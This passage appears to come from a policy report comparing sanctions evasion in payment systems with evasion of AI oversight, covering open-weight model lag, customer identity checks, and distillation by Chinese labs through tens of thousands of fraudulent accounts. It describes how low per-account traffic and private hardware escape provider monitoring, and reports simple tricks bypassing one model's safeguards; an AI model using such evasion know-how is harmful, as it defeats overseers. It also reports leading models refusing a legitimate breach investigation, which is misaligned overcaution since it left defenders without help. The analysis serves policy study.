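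The system's daily volume must have risen again after May, and by a wide margin. The year's total of 182.8 trillion yuan, spread over roughly 200 working days, comes to about 900 billion a day, close to the March record. The drop in May had looked like the end of a wartime spike, and the Financial Times' *Iran war opens 'golden window' for China's renminbi* also describes a surge that then fell back. The cause of the rebound can't be determined from the total. Ding Shuang, an economist at Standard Chartered, had already named other possible reasons for the March jump, including the yuan's stability, Chinese investment in the system and the growing number of banks in it.

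The turmoil also made it harder for Washington to enforce its own sanctions. On 17 April the Treasury extended a licence that let Russian crude oil already aboard ships reach its buyers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the aim was to avoid taking the oil off the market overnight and driving up prices. According to a critique in Georgetown Security Studies Review, the licence sends money back to Russia and leads buyers to expect more exceptions when prices rise.

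### How little the dollar has moved

On the usual measures, the dollar is about as dominant as before. It is on one side of 89 percent of currency trades, according to Georgetown Security Studies Review. The yuan is on one side of 8.5 percent, up 1.5 points since 2022, the largest gain of any currency. The yuan figures come from a Bank for International Settlements survey quoted in the Associated Press of Pakistan's *Use of Chinese yuan reaches 3.17% in global payments in September*. (Shares add up to 200 percent because every trade involves two currencies.) In June 2026 the dollar made up 51 percent of payments on SWIFT by value, the euro 22 percent, the pound 7 percent and the yuan less than 3 percent.

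Central banks' reserves have changed even less. The dollar's share is about 58 percent, and García Herrero puts the yuan's at 2.1 to 2.3 percent, barely different from a decade ago. The dollar's share fell from 71 percent in 1999 to just under 59 percent at the end of 2023, and most of that fall came before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. These figures, from *Yuan's share in global trade finance quadruples to 8% as de-dollarisation continues* (Aris 2026), don't support the article's claim that the dollar's decline sped up sharply after 2022. The yuan has done better in trade finance, the credit that covers goods in transit, where its share rose from under 2 percent in 2020 to over 8 percent by early 2025.

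Fair Observer's *China's Use of Renminbi and CIPS Challenges US Dollar but Falls Short* (2026) attributes the difference to what each use requires. To settle an invoice, a buyer and a seller need only a bank that will carry the payment. To hold savings or insure against exchange-rate swings, they need large markets where they can sell quickly at a fair price, and no other country's markets match America's.

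But reserves and currency trading are poor measures of oversight, because oversight depends on particular payments. The Carnegie Endowment puts annual trade between Russia and China at $240 billion, about 1 percent of the world's trade in goods. All of it could leave the dollar without visibly changing any global figure, yet those payments are some of the most important in the world for American sanctions officials to watch.

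### What sanctions did not cause

China began promoting the yuan in trade in 2010, before SWIFT had cut anyone off. According to García Herrero, the policy went badly at first. A surprise devaluation in August 2015 drove money out of the country, China's central bank lost about $1 trillion in reserves, and Beijing tightened controls on moving money abroad. CIPS opened in October 2015, and the campaign stalled for several years. China built CIPS partly out of ambition and partly out of worry about sanctions, since Chinese officials had studied what the West did to Russia over Crimea.

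Sanctions also don't fully explain the yuan's rise after 2022. American and European interest rates rose sharply in the same year that the West cut off Russian banks, while China's central bank has cut its main rate from 2.2 to 1.4 percent. The yuan became one of the cheapest currencies in Asia to borrow, which made it attractive for financing trade even to companies that did not fear sanctions. China's size as a trading partner has helped too. The share of China's goods trade settled in yuan has risen from about 13 percent in 2018 to close to 30 percent.

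Much of the traffic has little to do with trade. The report on Phoenix cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that bond investment makes up 46 percent of cross-border yuan transactions, more than any other use. García Herrero describes offshore lending and bond issues in yuan as largely a closed loop, in which Chinese companies borrow, Chinese banks lend and Chinese systems handle the payments. Rising totals on CIPS are therefore weak evidence that foreigners are moving away from the dollar.

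García Herrero nonetheless concludes that American and allied use of currencies and payment systems as weapons did more for the campaign than any policy Beijing could have designed. The timing makes this plausible, since the campaign achieved little in its first decade and took off after 2022. The evidence is stronger for Russia, where comparing the same firm's purchases from different countries shows that importers switched in response to the sanctions and the fear of being caught. Elsewhere, cheap yuan and sanctions arrived together, and the evidence that one mattered more than the other rests mostly on timing.

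In the table, the trigger is the event that gave users a reason to leave the existing payment system. A substitute counts as working once people could routinely pay through it, even if only within their own country.

| Case | Trigger | Years to a working substitute | Share moved | Lasted after relief? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, first removal from SWIFT | March 2012 | None; barter and middlemen | Unknown | No; banks rejoined SWIFT in 2016 |
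| INSTEX | May 2018 | Never worked; first payment after 1.8 | One transaction | Closed in 2023, with American sanctions still in force |
| Iran's oil sales in yuan | November 2018 | Under 8, on Chinese networks | Most oil sales to China | No relief yet |
| Mir cards | March 2014 | 1.8 | Domestic card payments; little abroad | No relief yet |
| SPFS | 2014 | About 3 | Modest, much of it inside Russia | No relief yet |
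| Russian imports in yuan | February 2022 | Under 1 | From 3.7 to 36.3 percent of imports in two years | No relief yet; the yuan's share recovered within months of the 2024 bank refusals |
| CIPS | Chinese policy from 2010; Crimea sanctions in 2014 | About 5 from the first, 1.5 from the second | Yuan at 6 to 7 percent of world payments on the broadest count | Does not apply; China has faced no comparable cut-off |

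## How quickly AI users can switch to models no one monitors

Russian importers moved a third of their purchases into yuan within two years because China had already built the network they needed. Similarly, someone who wants to leave an American AI service can already find a substitute online. In July 2026 Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. At half a byte per parameter, the model takes up 1.4 terabytes, which an office with a one-gigabit connection can download in a little over three hours. But to use it without a provider monitoring it, the office needs its own machines, and few offices have machines that could run it.

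### How AI differs from payments

An AI user can switch to an unmonitored model alone, whereas a bank that leaves SWIFT needs other banks to join it on another network. A popular model attracts more tools and more people who know how to fix it, but an unpopular one still answers its users' questions.

Switching is also easy, because many programs only send text to an AI service and get text back. Developers who use OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, can often switch by changing the model's name in their code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports a survey in which 79 percent of developers used open models, 71 percent used closed ones and 50 percent used both. These developers mostly already have a second option, which the imaginary trading firm considered spending $30 million to get for its payments.

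Open models are harder to run reliably in a business than to try out. In the same survey, they reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed models. Developers named computing costs (27 percent), upkeep (24 percent) and the difficulty of hosting (23 percent) as obstacles more often than poor performance (17 percent). Those who had stopped using open models mentioned cost about as often as those still using them, but complained more about operating them.

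Russia could write its own messaging software, but it could not copy SWIFT's 11,000 members. A copied AI model is complete, and its new owner can change it. Rohozinski cites AfriqueQwen-14B, which researchers in Montreal made by further training a model from the Chinese company Alibaba on 20 African languages. Washington hurt Mir abroad by sanctioning its operator, but a downloaded model needs no central operator. Sanctions on the developer might stop the next version, which would matter in time because a downloaded copy does not improve on its own.

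Importers who switched to a clumsier payment route could still settle their bills, but AI users who switch to a weaker model get worse answers. This can keep users on closed models, but only if their work is too hard for open ones and within reach of closed ones. Mozilla estimated in September that open and closed models could both handle software tasks that take a skilled person less than eight hours, and that neither could handle tasks of more than twelve. Only users with tasks in between needed a closed model. That range has since moved up, as closed models have taken on longer tasks.

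Answering a prompt with a model also takes more computing power than processing a payment. The 1.4 terabytes of Kimi K3 would fill the memory of more than forty top gaming cards, so most people who want to use it have to rent hardware or go through a company that hosts it. Smaller models need less hardware, but Mozilla found that the best one able to run on a single server scored ten points below the overall leader on an index that combines many tests, and the best able to run on a single chip scored 23 below. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of the research group's findings, models that fit on a consumer's chip match the best AI in the world within about a year.

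People who leave an American API escape monitoring only if they have their own hardware, and advanced hardware is concentrated in the United States. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Training a leading model also takes far more chips than running one, so users who leave depend on a few developers, most of them Chinese, who could stop giving their models away.

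### How far behind the downloadable models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models trail closed ones. For each open-weight model, it finds the first publicly available closed model to reach the same score on an index that allows comparison over time. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, led with 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

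Open models' lag behind the frontier has gone up and down. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when its weights came out in July 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on its release in November. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, by Jamie Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, used a similar measure to predict that open models would reach the frontier on that date. Raschka found the 93-day gap on the same date.

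Other measures mostly give longer lags. Epoch AI found that the lag averaged four months over the period from January to May 2026, a gap about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, about equal overall to a closed American model from December 2025.

Some of the difference comes from the tests. Developers can train on public questions, intentionally or not, which makes a model look better at real work than it is. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on tests with secret questions. Raschka's figure of 93 days may therefore be too low for someone who needs a model to do something unfamiliar.

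Open-weight models are further behind closed ones in cybersecurity, where governments have most reason to watch users. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026) compares Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, had found a gap of 4 to 7 months for slightly older open-weight models, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The two results overlap, so they do not show whether the gap has stopped closing.

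### Falling prices

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, summarise an Epoch AI study which found that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a test of doctoral-level science for about 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later another OpenAI model could do so for 0.04 cents. Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, at 66 percent a quarter, and about half as fast two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a score can briefly charge a premium.

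Estimates of how quickly AI prices fall vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work with figures from about threefold a year on one school mathematics competition to a thousandfold at some levels of performance. Mozilla reports that the list price of models comparable to GPT-4 fell 60-fold in 45 months, or roughly threefold a year.

Falling prices do not necessarily favour open models, because closed ones are getting cheaper too. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, concludes for this reason that open models threaten the leading companies less than they seem to. Mozilla reported in September that the best open model cost 60 percent as much as the closed leader and scored three points lower. That saving may not cover the staff a company needs to run the model itself. Open models can also become more expensive, as when DeepSeek raised its output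 prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 in August.

Cheaper AI also weakens oversight because jobs need fewer chips, regardless of who charges less. Suppose a job needs 1,000 rented chips today. If the number of chips fell as fast as the price Epoch AI reports, the same job would need about 77 next year and 6 the year after. A compute provider might question a customer renting 1,000 chips but not one renting 6, and many companies could buy 6 outright. The number of chips probably falls more slowly than the price, since part of the price drop comes from better chips and thinner profit margins.

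### Who uses open models now

Mozilla reports that eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 were open-weight, and seven of those eight were Chinese. DeepSeek overtook Google in weekly requests on 3 August, ending Google's 51-week lead. These rankings exclude companies that buy directly from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, and developers who choose OpenRouter may be unusually willing to try different models.

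The traffic on OpenRouter is also not hidden, because both OpenRouter and the host it forwards each request to handle the prompt. Stripe, the American payments company, agreed to buy OpenRouter in August, so a hub is forming around open models much as one formed around SWIFT. Most of OpenRouter's users chose it for convenience and have no reason to avoid it. But if a government used OpenRouter to exclude people, those people could download the same model and run it somewhere else, which a bank disconnected from SWIFT could not do.

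The release of Kimi K3 made this an issue in Washington. Dagher's *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (2026) says the White House then began weighing a ban on businesses using Chinese models, and Congress stepped up its inquiries into American companies that use them. Mozilla wrote the same month that Washington had debated a ban and decided against one. In August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) had described the administration as apparently looking for ways to regulate open models more generally.

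A ban would work on American companies with lawyers and auditors, and on American hosts, which would have to drop the models. Some of the hosts' customers would go back to closed American services. Others would move to private machines that nobody monitors, and people with something to hide would have the strongest reason to do so.

### How far ahead the monitored models are

When a new ability first appears in a closed model, everyone outside the developer who wants to use it has to send prompts to a company that can read them, until an open-weight model can do the same thing. Claude Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September 2026 and Kimi K3.1 Pro matched its score on 4 November, so this window lasted 64 days for that level of performance. The window is longer for anything Fable 5.1 could do that Kimi K3.1 Pro still can't. By 3 December, those abilities had been available only through companies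 that can read the prompts for 93 days, and the count was still rising. The lag measured on the day an open-weight model is released therefore covers only the shortest windows.

A lag in months gives no idea of how much better the monitored models are. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures a model's time horizon, meaning the length of task, in skilled human time, that it completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. The lead of the monitored models is then

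lead = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a three-month lag means that the leading model's time horizon is 2^(3 ÷ 3.6), or about 1.8, times that of the best unmonitored model. With the 6.5-month lag that Barry found in cybersecurity, the ratio is about 3.5. The longest time horizon that METR has measured on its newest tasks is 27 hours, so unmonitored users could have a model that handles tasks of about 15 hours with the shorter lag, or a little under 8 hours with the longer one.

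The result depends on the doubling time, and estimates of it have changed. In January, METR (2026) estimated 196 days, or about 6.5 months, over the whole record. Mozilla used 5.5 months for closed models and a lag of 4.4 months, taken from METR's data. The table gives the lead for each combination of doubling time and lag, with a nine-month lag representing the tests with secret questions.

| Lag of open models | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 5.5 months | Every 6.5 months |
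|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 4.4 months | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 6.5 months | 3.5 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 9 months | 5.7 | 3.1 | 2.6 |

These figures are rough, because the 6.5-month lag comes from hacking tests and the doubling time from software work more generally, and models may not improve at both at the same pace. Doubling the length of the tasks a model can handle also doesn't make it twice as dangerous.

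Closed models can keep a constant lead while unmonitored models grow more capable. If unmonitored models handle 8-hour tasks today and improve as fast as closed ones, they will reach 27 hours in a little over six months. A government can monitor users of the best AI for as long as the lead lasts, but Toner's adaptation buffer, the time before a particular ability spreads, is only three to seven months on most of these measures, and perhaps nine or ten if the secret tests are more accurate.

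### The hacking models of 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, because it could build complete cyberattacks without human help. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report for Anthropic that these organisations used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months after the announcement, they judged that GLM-5.3 had similarly strong abilities. In their tests, simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, while the same tricks failed against the Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM's developer, but CAISI had separately found that GLM-5.2's safeguards let it help build attacks.

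Defenders found the 10,000 vulnerabilities while attackers had no comparable model to download. This suggests that access to Mythos mattered, although the newsletter writer Uren (2026) had called the debate over it moot in June because open-weight models were catching up anyway. But finding a flaw protects users only once the fix reaches them. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned public security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users into working attacks on six versions, for roughly $1,000 each. A five-month head start helps defenders much less if users remain slow to update.

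### What could change the lag

Chinese developers have caught up partly through distillation, and they also buy American training data. Dagher cites reporting that the six leading Chinese labs together spend over $500 million a year with American companies that build practice environments for AI, such as simulated offices with tasks to complete. Four American companies have more than 75 percent of that market. Dagher wants the Justice Department to bar sales to listed Chinese developers and make the vendors check who their other customers are. This would be easier than checking AI users, because a vendor has only a handful of customers, all well known. These measures could slow down the next open model but would not affect the ones people already have.

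Closed developers could also pull ahead by learning from their customers. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that they may train their models continuously on user feedback. Someone who publishes a model and never sees how people use it can't do this. If closed developers do, each user who leaves also takes away some of the feedback that keeps the monitored models better.

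A Chinese developer may delay releasing a model's weights on safety grounds, as Z.ai did after announcing GLM-5.3 in August. A researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), believed no Chinese lab had publicly given that reason before. The delay lasted weeks at most, since by the end of September Fasano and colleagues were describing the model as released.

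Faster progress could widen the capability gap between open models and the best closed ones, even if open models stay the same number of months behind. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that the capabilities of Anthropic's models have recently advanced about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI now does some of the research. At that pace, a three-month lag leaves a model further behind than it used to. Open models may also improve faster, since their developers can use AI for research too, but those developers have fewer chips to run it on.

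There are also reasons to expect a shorter lag. In Mozilla's data, the time horizon of open models doubled every 3.9 months and that of closed models every 5.5. If both rates had continued, open models would have caught up in about eleven months. METR's newer estimate that the leading models' time horizon doubles every 3.6 months makes that unlikely for now. But more companies are publishing weights, including American ones. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December. Although it is twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro, American companies that want to avoid Chinese software would have less reason to stay with a closed service.

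### Whether the users most worth watching leave first

Users with something to hide have the strongest motive to leave any monitored system, but other people can stop them from leaving a payment system. A company that supplies a foreign army needs a willing bank before it can stop using dollars, and many banks refuse. A criminal who wants to stop using a monitored AI model doesn't need anyone's agreement, which is a bigger problem for oversight than any in the history of payments.

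The users who can be seen switching, though, mostly seem to want a cheaper model. Nathan Lambert, the AI researcher who writes Interconnects, expects open models to take over repetitive work, such as automating back-office tasks, where cost matters more than the last bit of quality. He still pays for the best closed model, as do many others. These users are little guide to what criminals do. Nobody counts the prompts run on private machines, so OpenRouter's rankings and Mozilla's survey would look the same even if all hackers had already switched.

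Some honest users leave because a monitored model refuses to help them. When Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing open models, was investigating a breach that involved OpenAI's models, the leading American models declined to assist. According to Axios, it used GLM-5.2 instead. Stricter refusals may stop some attackers, but they also send defenders to models that nobody monitors, which makes it harder for providers to tell what normal security work looks like.

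Several things still keep dangerous users on monitored services. Someone attacking a well-defended target may want the best model available rather than one six or seven months behind, which is a long time in this field. Using a monitored service under a false name or through a stolen account may be easier than running a private server. Developers who want to build their own frontier model cannot avoid oversight by downloading an existing one, and compute accounting was designed to find them.

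Novices gain the most from an AI that explains each step, but setting up a large model takes some skill, so they may stay on an ordinary chatbot, where the operator can see what they ask, for longer than professionals would. However, the skill needed is low and falling. Some hosts run open models and charge per request, and any chatbot will help a beginner install a small model because the question is innocent.

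## How well customer checks hold at AI companies

People who stay on a monitored AI service can still hide who they are, so the company may serve someone it has already banned. Developers mostly write their own rules about who may be a customer, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules are rather different.

### Bans by country and by owner

Anthropic does not sell to companies in China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, as Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) notes. Because a ban on countries alone misses their companies' foreign subsidiaries, Anthropic extended it in September 2025 to any organisation more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from those places, wherever it operates. The US Treasury uses almost the same test to extend sanctions to companies owned by people on its list. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to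 unsupported regions* (2025) explains the change by saying that Chinese law can force a company to share data or help the intelligence services, even if its staff object.

OpenAI blocks direct use of its models from mainland China but accepts some Chinese-owned companies in other countries. Since 20 November 2026, it has required any service that gives other people direct access to its models to get its approval, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026). An app that uses a model only inside its own features does not need this approval. OpenAI now reviews the intermediary but, like a correspondent bank, probably still has to trust it to know its own users.

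### Identity documents

Neither company asks every customer for government ID. Anthropic asks when a customer wants certain capabilities or when a routine check flags an account, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. The customer shows a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. An outside firm, Persona, holds the images, and Anthropic can view them when necessary, such as to review an appeal. Anthropic added ID checks to its privacy policy in July 2026, and a spokesperson said they applied to a small number of accounts that it had flagged but not banned, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026).

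OpenAI asks for business documents, personal ID or both before giving customers access to some products and models. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* limits each person to verifying one account or organisation, which makes it harder for one person to vouch for hundreds of accounts. Customers who fail verification keep their existing access, so the check protects only particular products.

OpenAI and Anthropic are strictest about models that are good at hacking. In April 2026 OpenAI added tiers to a programme for security professionals, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). People who passed the most thorough checks could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, which had fewer restrictions on sensitive security work. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations at first. Choosing customers one at a time is a much stronger check than checking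 a passport, but it can't work for a service with millions of users.

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. On 12 June Anthropic shut both models off for everyone, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic most likely had no reliable way to tell which of its customers were foreign. The government had lifted the controls by 30 June, after Americans had also been without access for more than two weeks.

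### What monitoring finds

An AI company can catch misuse without knowing a customer's real name. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns, according to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). The Russian group ran a fake research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know whom they were working for, and used ChatGPT to forge documents that looked leaked. The Iranian group invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. If both groups had used downloaded models on their own machines, OpenAI would not have seen their activity. Editors might still have caught the invented journalists, but would have had a harder time linking all seven to one operation. The bans did not prevent all the damage, since some of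 the Russian claims spread far enough for officials to deny them.

Prompts and account data can also reveal who is behind a false name. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the company traced fraudulent accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched others to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot AI. Anthropic caught a third company, MiniMax, while the distillation was still under way, before MiniMax released the model it was training.

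### Distillation through false accounts

Those three Chinese companies were using Claude for distillation, which means training their own models on its answers. None of them could legitimately have been a customer. Anthropic later accused Alibaba of a larger campaign in a letter to two senators dated 10 June 2026, according to a report carried by Euronext. The table gives Anthropic's counts.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts | Date of the accusation |
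|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 for DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax together | February 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | (as above) | February 2026 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | (as above) | February 2026 |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | June 2026 |

The Alibaba campaign ran for 45 days, from 22 April to 5 June. It averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 a day per account, which a busy programmer might send. An identity check looks at one account at a time, so it provides little evidence of misuse at that volume. The pattern shows up only when someone compares thousands of accounts used for the same narrow kind of help.

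Anthropic announced in February that it was tightening verification for the kinds of account that distillers used most, and the Alibaba campaign started two months later. The stronger checks evidently didn't stop it. They may have helped Anthropic find it, in which case part of the increase comes from better detection. Outsiders can't tell, because Anthropic can count only what it finds. The company also competes with these firms and has lobbied for tighter export controls, but OpenAI has made a similar accusation. In February it told the House Select Committee on the CCP that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around OpenAI's restrictions, according to Just Security.

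### The official advisory and China's denial

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and Federal Bureau of Investigation publicly accused six Chinese companies of distilling American AI models. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) says that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had taken billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy. They also called DeepSeek's stated training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out what the data would have cost.

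Parts of the advisory don't make sense. It says DeepSeek collected data for its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but its list of source models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1's release in January. DeepSeek may have used the newer models for later versions, but the agencies don't say that. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download.

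The most important claim for oversight is that Moonshot trained Kimi K3, the open-weight model it released in July 2026, on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, shut it off three days later and got permission to restore it at the end of the month, so Moonshot had a few weeks at most to collect the data and train on it. That could be enough time if the data went into the last stage of training, where a model learns to reason and use tools from a fairly small number of examples. Companies can also move quickly, as MiniMax did when it redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

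It is harder to judge whether distillation is the core of these companies' work. Billions of tokens is very little compared with the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek says it trained V3, though each token from a stronger model may be far more useful. If the agencies are right, better customer checks could widen the gap of a few months between open-weight and closed models, but they would change little if the companies would have got nearly as far without distillation.

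China rejected the accusation the next day. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength" and told the United States to stop making unfounded accusations. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to requests for comment. Stan (2026) notes in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* that the ministry did not address any of the claims about individual companies.

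### Customers in Singapore

Some Chinese companies could buy access to American AI without hiding who they were. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Google were selling AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies are on the Pentagon's list of firms it accuses of links to the Chinese military. Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI and Google are supplying AI to Chinese groups* recounts that both sellers confirmed the sales, which were legal. American law did not generally forbid supplying AI software to Chinese firms, even those on the Pentagon's list. Export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation at scale either, as Osmonbekov (2026) notes in Fortune. A developer that catches a distiller can often only enforce its own contract.

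The Next Web's *The Singapore side door* quotes OpenAI defending its policy to the newspaper: "We don't think nationality alone should decide access." In June, OpenAI had suspended Alibaba-linked users of its API after noticing what looked like distillation, and reported them to the US government.

Egan and Heim argued in 2023 for keeping Chinese cloud customers where American companies could watch them, and OpenAI's approach looks like a trial of that idea. OpenAI knew that it had Alibaba-linked customers and could cut them off, while Anthropic, which had banned Alibaba, ended up searching for almost 25,000 false accounts. However, the advisory dates Alibaba's distillation of GPT-5 to late 2025, about six months before the suspension. If that is right, Alibaba copied what it wanted even though OpenAI could watch it. OpenAI has not published counts to compare with Anthropic's. Anthropic's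 ownership ban also had gaps. In July, people familiar with the matter said that Chinese companies, including the financial technology group Ant, still had access to Anthropic's tools, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*. Anthropic was moving to shut them out.

### Hiding and copying

Customer checks fail both when someone uses a false account and when a lab copies a model's abilities, but copying damages oversight more. A student in Shanghai who uses Claude under someone else's name still sends every prompt to Anthropic. If Anthropic later finds the account, it can close it and review whatever records it kept. In Tan's terms this is evasion, like the shell company that still needs a bank in New York. A lab that has trained its own model on Claude's answers keeps the copied abilities after Anthropic closes its accounts. If it publishes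 the model, people who never had an account get those abilities too.

Hidden customers are therefore much more likely to be caught the longer they need the service. Suppose a developer's monitoring has a 10 percent chance each month of exposing any given hidden customer. Someone who needs the service for a year has a 72 percent chance of being found (1 − 0.9¹²). Someone who needs it for six weeks, about the length of the Alibaba campaign, has a 15 percent chance (1 − 0.9¹·⁵). This fairly weak monitoring would catch most long-term customers and miss most copiers. In practice it does worse, because people who lose one account often open another.

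Copiers have to come back if they want to keep up, because a copied model falls behind as new ones are released. MiniMax switched to the new Claude model within a day, which suggests that it valued fresh access highly. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took comfort in this on the day the advisory came out, saying that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us". That may hold for the race between countries, but it is less reassuring about a particular dangerous ability, because one successful copy is enough to put that ability beyond the developers' control.

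### How much banks' checks catch

Banks have had to check their customers for decades, under threat of heavy fines, and they still miss nearly all laundered money. In *Estimating Illicit Financial Flows* (2011), the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that criminals laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009. It estimated that authorities seized or froze much less than 1 percent of that, probably about 0.2 percent, or roughly $3 billion.

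The estimate is rough, since nobody can count laundered money directly. It measures only seizures, so it leaves out money that criminals never dared to bring to a bank and crimes that investigators solved with bank records. It also gives little information about the cases where the rules work best, such as a sanctioned company trying to pay under its own name. Still, 0.2 percent is so low that a newer and mostly voluntary system at AI companies is unlikely to keep determined people out.

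AI companies have one advantage over banks in that they can read their customers' requests. A bank sees names and amounts and has to guess what a payment is for. Anthropic found the distillers mainly from their traffic patterns and identified them afterwards. This kind of monitoring depends less on honest paperwork than banking rules do, but it can start only after the customer has access.

### Proposals for enforcement, and doubts about them

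The three agencies recommend that developers look for unusual accounts and prompts, share what they find with each other and with cloud companies, and subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers so that the copied data is less useful. Sharing seems the most helpful of these measures, because the distillers spread their work over several providers, each of which sees only its own part. Anthropic already passes technical indicators to other labs, cloud companies and the authorities.

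Altering answers is riskier. Suppose a company has 10 million accounts and 25,000 of them belong to distillers. A detector that catches 90 percent of the distillers and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else would flag 22,500 distillers and almost 100,000 honest customers. More than four in five of the customers who got worse answers would have done nothing wrong, and they would not have been told. A company could avoid most of these errors by acting only on large groups of coordinated accounts. Anthropic says it wants countermeasures that leave legitimate customers unaffected.

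Others want the government to act. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that Chinese companies should not get the most advanced models, wherever they operate. Feldman (2026) argues in *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* that Washington already has the tools to go after resellers who give banned customers in China access to American models. In its letter to the senators, Anthropic asked for penalties on the labs themselves and noted that Alibaba is listed in New York and operates in the United States.

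Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, expects most of these measures to achieve little. The resellers also serve professors, students, programmers and hobbyists, so their trade would stay profitable even if every AI lab stopped buying. Uren thinks the June order on Fable and Mythos would probably have stopped distillation, but only because it stopped nearly everyone from using the models. He thinks the market would adjust to anything milder. He finds action against named companies more promising. Like secondary sanctions, it should work better on a company with something to lose in America, such as Alibaba, than on a start-up with no business there.

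Uren sees the wider US relationship with China as the obstacle there. Reuters reported in mid-June that the Commerce Department had been about to add more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to the Entity List. The administration held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

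## How well control of chips holds when computing is rented abroad

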